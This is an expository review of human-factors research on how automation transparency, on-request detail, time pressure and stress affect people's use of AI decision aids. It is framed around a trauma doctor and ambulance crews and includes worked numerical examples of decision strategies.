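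*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results from two experiments that also let students choose how much to see. In the first, 73 students accepted 92% of correct advice with high transparency and 88% with low. The Recommender was right on 80% of missions, so this meant about three more correct decisions in every 100. But with high transparency, students were also more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general, and were not measurably better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

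The second experiment, with 88 students, suggests that practice matters. High transparency made no difference in the first 50 missions. But in the last 50, after training and 100 missions, students with high transparency were better than those with low transparency at telling right advice from wrong. A doctor who first sees such a display during an emergency may get little from it.

When the team pooled six of their experiments, high transparency improved accuracy, made correct decisions faster, reduced perceived workload and increased trust. But accuracy improved because people accepted more correct advice, and they were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

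In these experiments, showing the basis of the advice mostly helped when the AI was right, which fits poorly with the argument that it protects people when the AI is wrong. The charts don't seem to have worked by persuasion alone, since persuasion should also make people accept more wrong advice and leave them no better at telling right advice from wrong. Helping people accept right advice would still be useful in the trauma bay, where rejecting it can be fatal. For an officer deciding on a strike, accepting a wrong target is the greater danger, and the pooled results give little reason to think that a fuller display would prevent it.

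People may also take seeing the basis for advice as a reason not to check it. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants doing a similar task could verify the advice with a calculator, at a financial cost. They checked less often when transparency was higher, and their decisions were no more accurate. Reminding people to be careful may not solve this. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), higher transparency made people faster and more accurate, but messages telling people with misplaced trust to take their time and check the display had no further benefit.

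The effect of transparency also varies between people, which averages don't show. According to *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), people with good attention control used advice more accurately when transparency was higher, while those with worse control got no benefit.

### Twelve seconds instead of 25

The students in these experiments usually had enough time to look at the charts. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. High transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter time limit. Salatino and colleagues, describing the same experiment, add that people detected fewer of the aid's errors when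 they had less time.

Transparency can still help under time pressure. Suppose, as an invented example of the pattern the researchers describe, that cutting the limit to 12 seconds lowered accuracy from 80% to 74% with low transparency and from 85% to 79% with high transparency. The fuller display would add five percentage points at either limit, so a designer would still have a reason to choose it for a 12-second decision. But the experiment is evidence against the hope that a good display can make hurried checking as reliable as unhurried checking. That result fits FDA's reasoning better than the 2004 article alone does.

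It is unclear how far this carries over to a trauma bay. The participants had nothing else to do, while the trauma doctor is also listening to a colleague and watching a child. Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency has also not offset the drop in performance from doing a second task at the same time. But doctors know their work far better than students know the drone task. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, earlier experiments with experts in more realistic settings, such as nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have generally found that transparency helps. The drone display was also compact. It showed the full basis as three small charts in a fixed position, which have little in common with a page of text written by a language model.

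### Reasons that don't help people check

Written explanations have a more mixed record under pressure. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 online workers decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They judged each review without help, then saw an AI verdict and could change their answer. One group saw only the verdict. A second saw the verdict and highlights on the words that counted towards it, and a third saw the verdict and a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

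Each worker judged 24 reviews, eight under each of three conditions. A correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus in all three. In one condition a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, and in another the worker had to answer within 30 seconds to get the bonus. Haduong and Smith measured how often workers who were wrong at first switched to the AI's right answer, and how often workers who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

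Without the added pressure, ChatGPT's explanations made people better at switching to right answers and at resisting wrong ones. Either the threat of losing money or a time limit canceled this improvement. With highlighting, however, the threat of losing money made people better at switching to right answers and no worse at resisting wrong ones. Under the time limit, people with either kind of explanation did worse on both measures. One worker recalled of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

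Some details of this pattern may be noise. Several of the differences were between 5% and 8%, and in the statistical models neither pressure nor the type of explanation predicted how often people switched to right answers, though pressure did predict overall accuracy. People also had very little to check the advice against, since people working alone get only about 55% of these reviews right.

Haduong and Smith think the workers rushed more than they had to, because they used only about 20 of their 30 seconds on average. But the reviews were 45 to 120 words long and would take 11 to 30 seconds to read at Brysbaert's average reading speed, so workers with the longest reviews had no time left for an explanation.

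ChatGPT's explanations were also not part of the basis for the advice. A separate, simpler program classified the reviews, and ChatGPT then wrote a justification for whatever verdict that program had reached. It could have justified the opposite verdict just as easily. A doctor who reads such an explanation learns nothing about where the advice came from, and loses time she could have spent looking at the blood pressure reading. The inputs that the FDA wants developers to identify are more useful for this purpose, because she can compare them with the patient.

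Even an accurate explanation of how a system works can hinder the people using it. DST Group (2017), the research arm of Australia's defence department, concluded from earlier studies that some transparency seemed to help operators but too much could make them perform worse. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. People who saw how the model calculated its prediction were worse at noticing and correcting its large errors than people who saw only the prediction, apparently because they had too much to take in. Both groups could see the clue to the errors, which was an apartment's odd combination of rooms.

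## The case for a short view with detail on request

If too much information can keep people from noticing a system's errors, a designer can hide most of it until someone asks. The trauma doctor first sees a few lines that take about ten seconds to read. Usually they agree with what she sees and hears, and she acts. When something doesn't fit, such as a very low blood pressure in a child with a strong pulse, she taps that line to see the readings behind it.

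The best argument for this design is that the doctor knows things the designer can't. The designer must decide months ahead how much to show, without knowing that the cuff will slip or that this doctor has treated a hundred such injuries. The doctor also knows roughly how much time she has, which varies by patient. The same screen can serve a doctor who has 20 seconds and one who has five minutes. The FDA's advice on avoiding overload amounts to much the same design.

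Showing detail only on request can also leave people more time for the cases that need it. Suppose a doctor would get 20 of 100 cases wrong using only the short view, and the detail would correct all 20 mistakes. She has time to open it in 40 cases. If those 40 include all 20 mistakes, she gets every case right, but if she picks them at random, she can expect to get 12 wrong.

A short view with detail on request works only if people recognize when the short view is inadequate and have time to open more. Recognizing this is difficult because they have to judge the short view largely by looking at it. They can easily spot a missing blood pressure, but if the summary shows a reading without saying that the ambulance crew took it 20 minutes ago, they see no sign that anything is missing.

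### Operators who choose how much to see

Tatasciore and colleagues tested this design in their two experiments with the drone display. Each student worked with fixed low and high transparency, and also completed 50 missions on which they could choose the level. The researchers hoped that people who asked for the charts would study them more closely and catch more of the Recommender's mistakes.

In the first experiment, students looked over each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and chose a level before the advice appeared. They then had up to 24 seconds to decide. In the second, the advice and the low-transparency display appeared immediately, and students could click for the charts at any point in the 30 seconds they had.

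| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose high transparency | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

Students who could choose the transparency level were not measurably better at telling right advice from wrong than with either fixed level. They accepted right advice more often than with low transparency (91% against 88% in the first experiment), but they didn't reject wrong advice more often. Their decision times didn't differ significantly. In the first experiment, they found the work more demanding when they had to choose.

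These numbers can be read more favorably. In the first experiment, students accepted nearly as much correct advice when they had a choice as with fixed high transparency, though they opened the charts on fewer than half the missions. The charts did little in that experiment to help people tell right advice from wrong, so choosing to see them could hardly have done more. The second experiment is the better test because the effect of fixed high transparency was closer to what the team had found before, but the choice still brought no gain.

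Students' reasons for opening the charts may matter more than how often they opened them. In the first experiment, they rated the missions on which they chose the charts 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the others. Higher stakes made no significant difference. Students chose the charts on 40% of missions where a mistake cost them more of their bonus and on 37% of the rest. In the second experiment, 63% of those who ever opened the charts said they had based the decision on difficulty.

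But the advice can be right on a hard mission, and the Recommender can fail to account for rain on a mission that looks easy. In the first experiment, students chose before seeing the advice, so they couldn't have responded to anything suspicious in it.

The experiments don't show whether the charts helped on the missions where students asked for them. Those missions were probably harder, so comparing them with the rest would make the charts look worse than they were. Researchers could avoid this bias by turning down a random half of the requests.

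Detail on request did better in an earlier drone experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe. People who could request information as they needed it did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, and were about as accurate. This advantage may matter less in practice, because few designers would make a trauma doctor step through all the information.

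In a related setting, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, found that operators performed better with an assigned level of automation than when they could choose one. A level of automation is how much of the work the machine does, not how much it displays, so the result bears on this design only indirectly. Still, the researchers warned engineers that the control operators want may differ from the control they need, and that warning applies to both.

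### What people do with the detail they ask for

People who request more detail may not know which part of it to use. Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009) had people decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads, based on a forecast of the overnight temperature. Some got only the forecast. Others also got one fixed addition: the lower end of the range with an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature, both ends of that range, or the probability of freezing. The last group could request any or all of these. Most requested several kinds over the course of the task, and they did worse than those given a fixed addition.

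One well-chosen figure could be more useful than several. Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 and leaving an icy road unsalted costs $5,000. Salting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%, so a forecast of "30% chance of freezing" is enough to decide. Adding an expected temperature of 34°F and a range from 29 to 39 wouldn't change the right decision, but seeing an expected temperature above freezing might reassure someone enough that they don't salt.

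The experiment is a somewhat unfair test of the trauma doctor's screen, because the items on its menu were different ways of expressing the same uncertainty, whereas a medical record contains separate facts. Many people also narrowed their requests as they learned which items were useful, so more practice might have closed the gap. But the experiment is evidence that offering everything isn't a safe choice for a designer who can't decide what matters.

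*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) examthe question of how requesting information changes how people use it. Online participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, much as a border guard compares a traveler with a passport. An AI labeled each pair "match" or "mismatch" and was right on 92.5% of them.

In one experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs of faces. For half the pairs, the AI's verdict appeared alongside the faces. For the other half, people had to press a key to see it, which they did 27% of the time. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two arrangements, but people followed the verdict more when they had asked for it. This helped when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did best on the pairs where they hadn't asked for its verdict.

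Another experiment, with 77 people, tested something closer to a short view with detail on request. The screen always showed the AI's verdict, and a similarity rating appeared either with it or only when people asked. The AI called every pair rated above 60% a match, so a rating of 62% would reveal a close call. Overall accuracy again didn't differ significantly. But this time people who asked for the rating followed the AI less, and when its verdict was right they did worse than people who saw the rating automatically.

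Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for a verdict when they can't make up their minds, and for a rating when they already doubt the verdict. The rating doesn't remove that doubt, even when it should. If that is right, the same rating affects people differently depending on whether they had to ask for it, so a designer who hides evidence behind a button may change how people respond to it as well as how many see it.

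The request rates also give a rare direct measure of how well people recognize when they need more detail. People asked for the rating on 20% of the pairs where the verdict was wrong and 12% of those where it was right, so they had some sense of when to look further, but only a limited one. In 1,000 pairs, the AI would be wrong about 75 times, and people would ask for the rating on only 15 of those. They would also ask for it on 111 of the 925 pairs where the verdict was right, so about seven in eight requests would concern a correct verdict.

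These experiments did not test time pressure. The faces stayed on the screen until people answered.

### Time to open more

The detail was also unusually easy to open in the drone experiments. Tatasciore and colleagues made sure the charts didn't clutter the screen or take time to load, because people in a pilot study had been reluctant to open them. The students still left them closed on more than half the missions. To see the detail, a trauma doctor would have to look away from the child and reach for a screen, or ask someone else to open it.

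At Brysbaert's average reading speed, a doctor reads a 40-word summary in ten seconds. If she has a minute and keeps 30 seconds for judgment and action, 20 seconds remain. If she takes five of those to decide to open more, tap the screen and find her place, she has 15 left, enough for about 60 words. The detail she opens therefore has to be nearly as short as the summary. Tapping "blood pressure low" should bring up the last few readings with their times, not the whole record.

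She may also be right not to tap. Let *p* be the chance that the detail will correct a wrong decision, *H* the harm that the wrong decision would do, *h* the harm from each second of delay, and *t* the number of seconds the detail takes. Opening it is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *h* × *t*.

If the wrong decision would do as much harm as a two-minute delay and the detail has a 10% chance of preventing it, the doctor should spend at most 12 seconds on the detail. If the chance is 2%, she should spend no more than about two seconds, which in practice means acting on the short view. Nobody does this calculation at a bedside, but it implies that rarely opening the detail isn't by itself evidence of carelessness, and that the design gives less protection as the deadline shortens, even with sensible users. The doctor's estimate of that chance also comes partly from the short view, so a summary that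 hides a problem well will make her think there is little to gain from opening more.

People usually get more detail from a general-purpose chatbot by asking a follow-up question and reading a second answer. This is slower than tapping for detail and makes the first answer more important. Developers can shape that answer through the instructions they give their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a commitment that people should have easy access to trustworthy "safety-critical information". The commitment applies to OpenAI's own consumer products, not to a tool that a hospital supplier builds on the same models.

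When OpenAI announced an update to the document, it said its style guidance aims for "clarity and usability", whether the output is bullet points, code or a voice conversation. A short first view would meet that aim, but a 600-word answer with clear headings might too, so a designer can't use it to decide how much to show someone who has a minute.

### Letting the system choose the moment

Designers can have the system show the detail automatically if they doubt that people will open it when needed. Kokje and colleagues tested a simple version of this in their last experiment. The 86 participants judged faces without help, with the AI's verdict always visible, or with a verdict that appeared only if it contradicted the answer they had just given, which they could then change.

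People were right on 93.2% of pairs when the AI's verdict appeared only when it disagreed with them, and on about 92.3% when it always appeared, not a significant difference. Both arrangements beat working alone. By Kokje and colleagues' figures, the AI was right in about 64% of the disagreements, and people switched to its answer in 44% of them. They chose when to switch well enough to end up slightly more accurate than the AI alone.

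This kind of alert can't help when the person and the AI make the same mistake. People followed wrong advice in 2.1% of all their decisions when the AI's verdict was always shown, and in 0.9% with the alert. But in another 1.9% of decisions with the alert, their own first answer matched the AI's wrong verdict, so no alert appeared. People also need time to make a first decision on every case.

A system can also respond to what a person hasn't looked at. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested an aid for military commanders who supervise several drones at once. Their 25 participants, mostly students with some military training, guarded a simulated convoy using three 70-inch displays and a touchscreen table. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. If they hadn't looked at a critical change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the aid alerted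 them with a message, a change of color or a blinking box. Otherwise it showed nothing extra.

Each participant did one session with the aid and one without. The score, out of 100, combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. Participants scored higher with the aid overall, but the gain appeared only among those who did the unaided session first. Those who started with the aid scored about the same in both sessions.

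Jei and colleagues think the aid may work best for people who already know the task, but ordinary practice could produce the same pattern. Suppose the aid adds 10 points and a first session of practice adds another 10. People who start without the aid would then gain 20 points in their second session, while people who start with it would gain 10 from practice and lose 10 when the aid is removed. This would happen even if the aid helped beginners as much as people who know the task. An experiment with 25 people, all of whom used both versions, can't show which explanation is right.

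It is also unclear whether the aid made anyone faster. The researchers interrupted each session twice and measured how long people took to decide when they came back. For complex decisions, the median was 7 seconds with the aid and 11 without it. For simple ones, it was 5 seconds with the aid and 4 without it. Neither difference was significant. 88% of participants said they hadn't noticed the cues, which suggests the cues didn't annoy them but makes the higher scores harder to explain. A few remembered the messages, and one thought he or she might have sent a replacement drone late without them.

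Such aids may work partly because they point out fewer things. Jei and colleagues cite an experiment by Frame and colleagues (2022) that compared two tools for highlighting parts of military intelligence images. One tool highlighted every person and vehicle, while the other highlighted only the relevant elements, including less obvious ones such as gas canisters. People identified the essential elements better with the selective tool.

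Someone still has to decide what is relevant. Jei and colleagues wrote the list of critical changes in advance, and their aid couldn't point out an event that wasn't on it. The aid also assumed that people had noticed a change once they looked at the right area, although people can look straight at something and miss it. A version for the trauma bay could flag a blood pressure reading that the doctor hadn't looked at, but it would warn her that the reading was 20 minutes old only if its designers had anticipated that problem.

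## How time pressure and stress change the way people decide

As a time limit shrinks, people seem to respond in three ways, roughly in this order. They work faster, then ignore the less important cues, and finally switch to a simpler decision strategy.

### From working faster to deciding differently

This order comes from *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986), a study of how Duke University students chose between gambles. Each problem offered four gambles on the same four events, with payoffs of up to $9.99. The computer hid each probability and payoff in a box that opened only while the mouse pointer was on it, so the researchers could see what the students looked at, for how long and in what order.

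Sixteen students made half their choices among gambles with no time limit and half with a limit of 15 seconds. Without a limit, they opened boxes of information 35 times per problem on average and looked for 0.67 seconds each time. With 15 seconds, they opened boxes about 17 times and looked for 0.49 seconds. About a third of the time they saved came from looking faster, and the rest came from opening fewer boxes. They also spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely event (40% instead of 37%). They may also have changed strategy, comparing all the gambles on one event more often instead of studying one gamble at a time (*p* = .059).

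Ten other students had a limit of 25 seconds. They also looked through the information faster, and may have concentrated a little more on the most likely event, but they showed no sign of changing strategy. Payne and colleagues inferred that people change strategy only when working faster and skipping cues don't save enough time. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because a shift that barely showed up among 16 students could easily have gone unnoticed among ten.

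Other experiments support the separate responses better than they support their order. *Satisficing in split-second decision making is characterized by strategic cue discounting* (Oh, Beck and colleagues, 2016) found that people with enough time weighed all the cues nearly as well as possible, but dropped the least informative ones when they had less than a second. *Inferences under time pressure* (Rieskamp and Hoffrage, 2008) compared people's answers in three experiments with those that different strategies would give. A strategy that weighs every cue predicted the answers best under low time pressure, while the best predictor under high pressure was a strategy that uses the most important cue and turns to the next one only to break a tie. This was true whether people had a fixed limit for each choice or lost out by being slow.

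In a more recent experiment on the same change, *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun (2022) had 16 people sort panels of symbols into two classes, with one, three or five seconds per panel. Three patterns of symbols, or features, could appear in a panel, and two of them gave some information about its class. People relied almost entirely on one of these two features when they had one second, but also gave weight to the other when they had three or five.

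People who used a single cue didn't always use it well. People were right on 64% of panels with five seconds, 62% with three and 52% with one, when the best possible score was 80%. The reported frequencies imply that someone who always followed the first feature would have been right about 72% of the time. With one second, some people presumably missed the deadline or didn't have time to find that feature among the other symbols.

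Time pressure may also lead people to give more weight to unfavorable cues, as it did in Wright's 1974 work on the "harassed decision maker." This could be sensible in a trauma bay, where one alarming reading can matter more than several normal ones. But a false alarm, such as a low reading from a slipped blood pressure cuff, could also do more damage when the doctor is in a hurry.

### Three hospitals and four cues

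An invented example shows what people gain and lose by simplifying. An ambulance crew has to choose between three hospitals for an injured child. Each hospital is scored from 0 to 10 on each of four cues, and each cue has a weight based on how much it matters.

| Cue | Weight | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 4 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Surgeons ready | 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Care for children | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
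| Blood in stock | 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| **Weighted total** | | **52** | **67** | **71** |

To weigh everything, the crew multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results for each option. South has the highest total, 7 × 4 + 8 × 3 + 6 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 71. This takes 40 steps: reading 4 weights and 12 scores, 12 multiplications, 9 additions, 2 comparisons and the choice.

Using the top cue alone takes 13 steps. The crew reads the four weights, makes three comparisons to find the largest, reads three closeness scores, makes two more comparisons and chooses East. The two methods give different answers because East is the closest hospital but has few surgeons ready.

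A strategy called elimination by aspects falls between these two. The crew rejects every hospital below some cut-off on the most important cue, then does the same with the next cue until one hospital is left. With a cut-off of 5, North fails on closeness and East fails on surgeons, which leaves South after 22 steps. The result depends on the cut-off: at 8, only East would pass the first round, so the crew would choose East.

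If each step takes half a second, weighing everything takes 20 seconds. If the crew has only 12 seconds and weighs everything one hospital at a time, they will finish only North's total. If they then go with the best total so far, they will pick North, the worst of the three. They would do better to use closeness alone and pick East, which is nearly as good as South. Ambulance crews don't multiply scores in their heads, but anyone who reads a full paragraph about each option in turn can run out of time in the same way.

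The top cue is a better guide when it carries much more weight than the others. If closeness had a weight of 7 instead of 4, East would outscore South 94 to 92, and the crew would lose nothing by ignoring the other three cues.

Payne and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind on thousands of random problems with two, five or eight options and as many cues. They scored each strategy from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for always finding the option with the highest weighted total. These are some of the results without a limit and with a limit of 50 steps:

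| Strategy | Very unequal weights, no limit | Very unequal weights, 50 steps | Similar weights, no limit | Similar weights, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Top cue alone | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Add up the scores and ignore the weights | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Under the tight limit, weighing everything went from the best strategy to the worst, because it often ran out of steps before reaching some of the options. The strategies that started with the most important cue did best when the weights were very unequal, but adding up all the scores and ignoring the weights worked better when the weights were similar.

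Weighing everything scores a perfect 1.00 without a time limit only because the researchers used the weighted total as the right answer. In practice nobody knows the correct weights, and a method that uses all the cues can give too much importance to weak ones. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) avoided defining the right answer this way by testing strategies on questions with known answers, such as which of two German cities has more people. In the simulation, a rule that decides using only the best cue that distinguishes the two cities was at least as accurate as methods that used every cue.

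People can learn to choose a suitable strategy, at least in a repetitive task. On a similar scale of 0 to 1, the students scored 0.33 with a 15-second limit and 0.63 with no limit in the first half of the session. By the second half, after about ten hurried choices, the loss from time pressure had disappeared, and they scored 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it.

Aiming for accuracy doesn't necessarily help. *When time is money* reports an experiment in which delay cost people money. Those whose goal was to choose accurately had lower expected payoffs than those whose goal was to save effort.

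### Settling for less evidence

People can also save time by settling for weaker evidence. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) explains that psychologists often model a decision as a running tally of evidence. Each piece of evidence moves the tally towards one answer or the other, with some noise, and the person decides when the tally reaches a threshold. A hurried person lowers the threshold, which makes decisions faster but means a few misleading pieces of evidence can determine the answer.

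To see how much this can cost, suppose that the doctor looks at cues one by one, that each points the right way with probability *p*, and that she decides once one answer is ahead by *k* cues. If the cues are independent and equally strong, the probability that she is right is

*p*^*k* ÷ (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.7 and a required lead of three, she is right 93% of the time and needs between six and seven cues on average. If she lowers the required lead to one, she decides on the first cue she sees and is right 70% of the time.

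Someone who lowers the threshold stops early and uses whichever cues came first, while someone who drops the least important cues still uses the best ones, wherever they are. The two responses lead to the same decision only if the best cues are at the top of the screen.

Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, found evidence of lower thresholds in an online game. Their 99 participants repeatedly picked one of four options and learned the payoffs, with either no time limit or 0.4 seconds per choice. With the limit, they decided on less evidence and repeated their previous choice more often, and the payoff from that choice had less effect on what they chose next. For a doctor, the equivalent would be repeating the last treatment she gave without asking whether it suits the current patient. However, decisions made in 0.4 seconds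 may not work like those made in a minute.

Even a generous time limit can make people decide too early. Gonthier gave people Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which they pick the missing piece of a pattern, with ample time for everyone to finish. They sped up more than they needed to from the first puzzle, and their accuracy was 0.35 standard deviations lower than that of people with no limit. They were less accurate even when they spent as long on a puzzle as people with no limit did. An aid that displays a countdown could therefore cause mistakes even when the doctor has time to spare, which supports van der Vegt and colleagues' decision to leave out the second-by-second clock.

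### Stress narrows attention

Stress can make people choose too early even without a deadline. In a 1987 experiment by Keinan, 101 students solved multiple-choice problems on a computer with no time limit, some under the threat of electric shocks. The threatened students were more likely to answer before looking at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically.

Doroc's finding that stress had little effect on the quality of decisions unless people were also short of time seems to contradict this. But the tasks and the sources of stress were different, and an incomplete search doesn't always lead to a worse choice. If the best option is near the top of the list, a person who stops early will still find it.

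Ambulance crews describe a similar narrowing of attention. For *From 911 to Hospital*, researchers interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians across the United States, with one to 35 years of experience. One said that in high-pressure situations "you get tunnel vision" and might miss things that would come up in a relaxed conversation about the patient's history. Focusing this way may be worthwhile when the patient can't breathe, but attention doesn't always narrow to what matters most. Someone busy with a difficult procedure may fail to notice that the patient's vital signs are getting worse.

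Some interviewees rejected the idea that people rise to the occasion in an emergency. "I believe that we all fall to the level of our training," said one, who described relying on protocols. The paper cites an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues that fits this account. Paramedics treating a simulated heart patient under high stress still carried out the well-rehearsed actions on their checklist, but they communicated less well, remembered less about the case and got lower ratings for overall performance.

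If stress leaves rehearsed actions mostly intact, an aid that follows the order of a familiar protocol should be easier to use than one that requires a new routine. Memory loss under stress is also a reason to keep important findings on the screen after someone has called them out. But according to the same paper, people who feel they can cope with the demands may become more attentive under stress, while those who feel overwhelmed tend to remember less and lose their understanding of the task as a whole.

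### Experts who don't compare options

Experienced people may not compare options at all. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about difficult decisions. The commanders mostly described recognizing a situation as a familiar type, which brought a typical response to mind. They imagined carrying it out and, if they foresaw no problem, acted. Otherwise they adjusted the response or thought of another. Klein called these recognition-primed decisions.

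A trauma doctor might work the same way. She sees a pale child with a fast pulse and a tender abdomen, recognizes internal bleeding and starts preparing blood, without scoring three treatments on four cues. The most useful information for her is whatever identifies the type of case, along with anything that doesn't fit it. A table comparing treatments would be less useful because she isn't comparing them.

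Recognition can fail when a case only resembles a familiar one. A child whose pulse is racing from pain and fear can look like a child who is bleeding, and a doctor who has already decided the child is bleeding may not look for the sign that would tell the two apart. A short line from the aid, such as "blood pressure normal on three readings", could then help more than a long explanation.

The evidence for recognition comes largely from people's memories of their decisions, and they may forget options they briefly considered and rejected. It also doesn't show that experts have a method that others lack. *From 911 to Hospital*, summarizing earlier research on paramedics, says that experts decide better because they grasp the situation faster and more fully. Novices also try to recognize situations, but they know fewer patterns and find it harder to keep track of the scene. Most of the experiments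 on time pressure used students or online volunteers in unfamiliar tasks, so their results probably apply better to new doctors than to experienced ones.

### Do hurried people take more risks?

Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people take more risks. Wu and colleagues found that their participants chose options with uncertain payoffs less often when hurried, but also cite other experiments that found the opposite.

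Part of the disagreement may come from wording. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, gave 26 students an imaginary sum, such as 60 yuan, and asked them to choose between a gamble and a certain outcome. The gamble offered a 25% chance of keeping all the money and a 75% chance of losing it. The researchers described the certain outcome either as "Keep 15 yuan" or as "Lose 45 yuan", which come to the same thing. These are the shares of choices in which students took the gamble:

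| Wording of the certain outcome | No time limit | 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| What the student keeps | 36% | 11% |
| What the student loses | 49% | 85% |

Time pressure made the students more cautious with one wording and more willing to take risks with the other, so an experiment with only one wording would have missed half of this result. But the result is less solid than it looks, because in a second experiment with 24 students, the wording still mattered but its effect did not grow significantly under time pressure. The instructions and feedback also differed. When there was no time limit, the researchers asked students to consider carefully and showed them their points after each choice, while hurried students were told only when they had been too slow.

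"Risk" also means different things in different experiments. The students in Gong and colleagues' experiment knew the odds, but Wu and colleagues' participants had to find out each option's payoff. Choosing an uncertain option was partly a way for them to learn, so a person with 0.4 seconds to decide may avoid uncertain options because they have given up on learning, without having become more cautious.

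Careless answers can also look like a change in attitude to risk. Suppose someone takes a gamble 20% of the time when unhurried. Under time pressure, their attitude to risk stays the same, but they press a button at random on one choice in five. They will now take the gamble 26% of the time (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50%) and seem bolder. The same random presses would make someone who normally takes it 80% of the time drop to 74% and seem more timid.

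People who work in emergencies have chosen to do so. *Risk, time pressure and selection effects* points out that people differ in how well they cope with time pressure and, outside the laboratory, can seek it out or avoid it. Experiments that assign time pressure at random therefore include people who would never take a job in a trauma bay.

These findings are a reason for designers to be careful with wording. "20% of children like this die without blood" and "80% of children like this survive without blood" state the same fact, but a doctor with no time to convert one into the other may react to them differently. The findings don't give designers grounds to expect hurried doctors to be generally bolder or more cautious.

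### Putting the right cue first

The order in which a display presents information matters more when people have less time, because they look at fewer things and may settle for the first few. Some direct evidence comes from Gong and colleagues' second experiment, in which students chose between a gamble and another option, with one appearing half a second before the other. With a one-second limit, students took the gamble 54% of the time when it appeared first and 41% when it appeared second. Without a limit, the difference was small and in the opposite direction, with 46% taking the gamble when it appeared first and 50% when it appeared second.

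For the ambulance crew, a screen that listed closeness first and marked it as the most important cue would cut the top-cue method from 13 steps to 6, because the crew would no longer have to read and compare the weights. Showing the hospitals side by side would also help, because the crew could compare all three on closeness before looking at anything else. A language model that answers with separate paragraphs on North, East and South, in that order, makes this harder, and a reader who runs out of time may never read about the best hospital.

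Leading with one cue is a good idea only when that cue outweighs the others. If several cues matter about equally, the simulation suggests that a rough total, such as "4 of 5 signs point to bleeding", is more useful. The total is quick to read and uses all the signs. It doesn't show which signs those are, but the doctor could open the list if she had time. If the designer puts a recommendation first, she may anchor on it as she reads the rest.

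The first information to arrive often shouldn't stay at the top of the screen. Nineteen of the 25 emergency clinicians described reports getting distorted as they passed from caller to dispatcher to crew. One had repeatedly gone to calls about abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. If a screen kept the dispatcher's description at the top because it came first, hurried crews would start from an unreliable cue. Crews do have time to read on the way to the patient, and one paramedic looks up protocols during the drive. An aid could show more detail then than anyone could use at the scene.

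An AI system could emphasize the decisive cue for each patient, such as blood pressure for a child who may be bleeding or level of consciousness for one with a head injury. It may be better to make that cue larger or brighter than to list it first, because a doctor can find a cue at a glance when it stays in its usual place.

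## What people assume about information they were not shown

When an aid shows a doctor only a few cues about each patient, she still has to act as if she knew the others. If she injects a child with an antibiotic, she is treating the child as not allergic to it, whether or not she thought about allergies. Her response to a missing fact depends largely on whether she notices that it is missing.

### Filling a gap with an assumption

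Lipshitz and Strauss (1997), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, studied how people handle doubts they are aware of. They asked 102 students at the Israeli military's staff college, most of them officers, to write about a decision they had made under uncertainty. The researchers sorted 122 instances of coping into five types. The examples here involve a trauma doctor who doesn't know whether a child is allergic to a drug.

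| Way of coping | What the doctor might do | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the uncertainty | Ask the child's mother | 25% |
| Prepare for trouble | Give the drug and keep treatment for a reaction at hand | 23% |
| Make an assumption | Take it that there is no allergy | 22% |
| Weigh pros and cons | Compare the danger of infection with that of a reaction | 19% |
| Suppress the doubt | Ignore the question or go with a hunch | 11% |

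The officers made assumptions more often when they lacked information (12 of 36 instances) than when they couldn't make sense of the situation or choose between options (15 of 86). No officer described putting a number on the uncertainty.

In assumption-based reasoning, a person fills a gap in their information with a belief that goes beyond what they know but is consistent with it. They act on that belief, and drop it if it conflicts with new evidence or with other things they have reason to believe.

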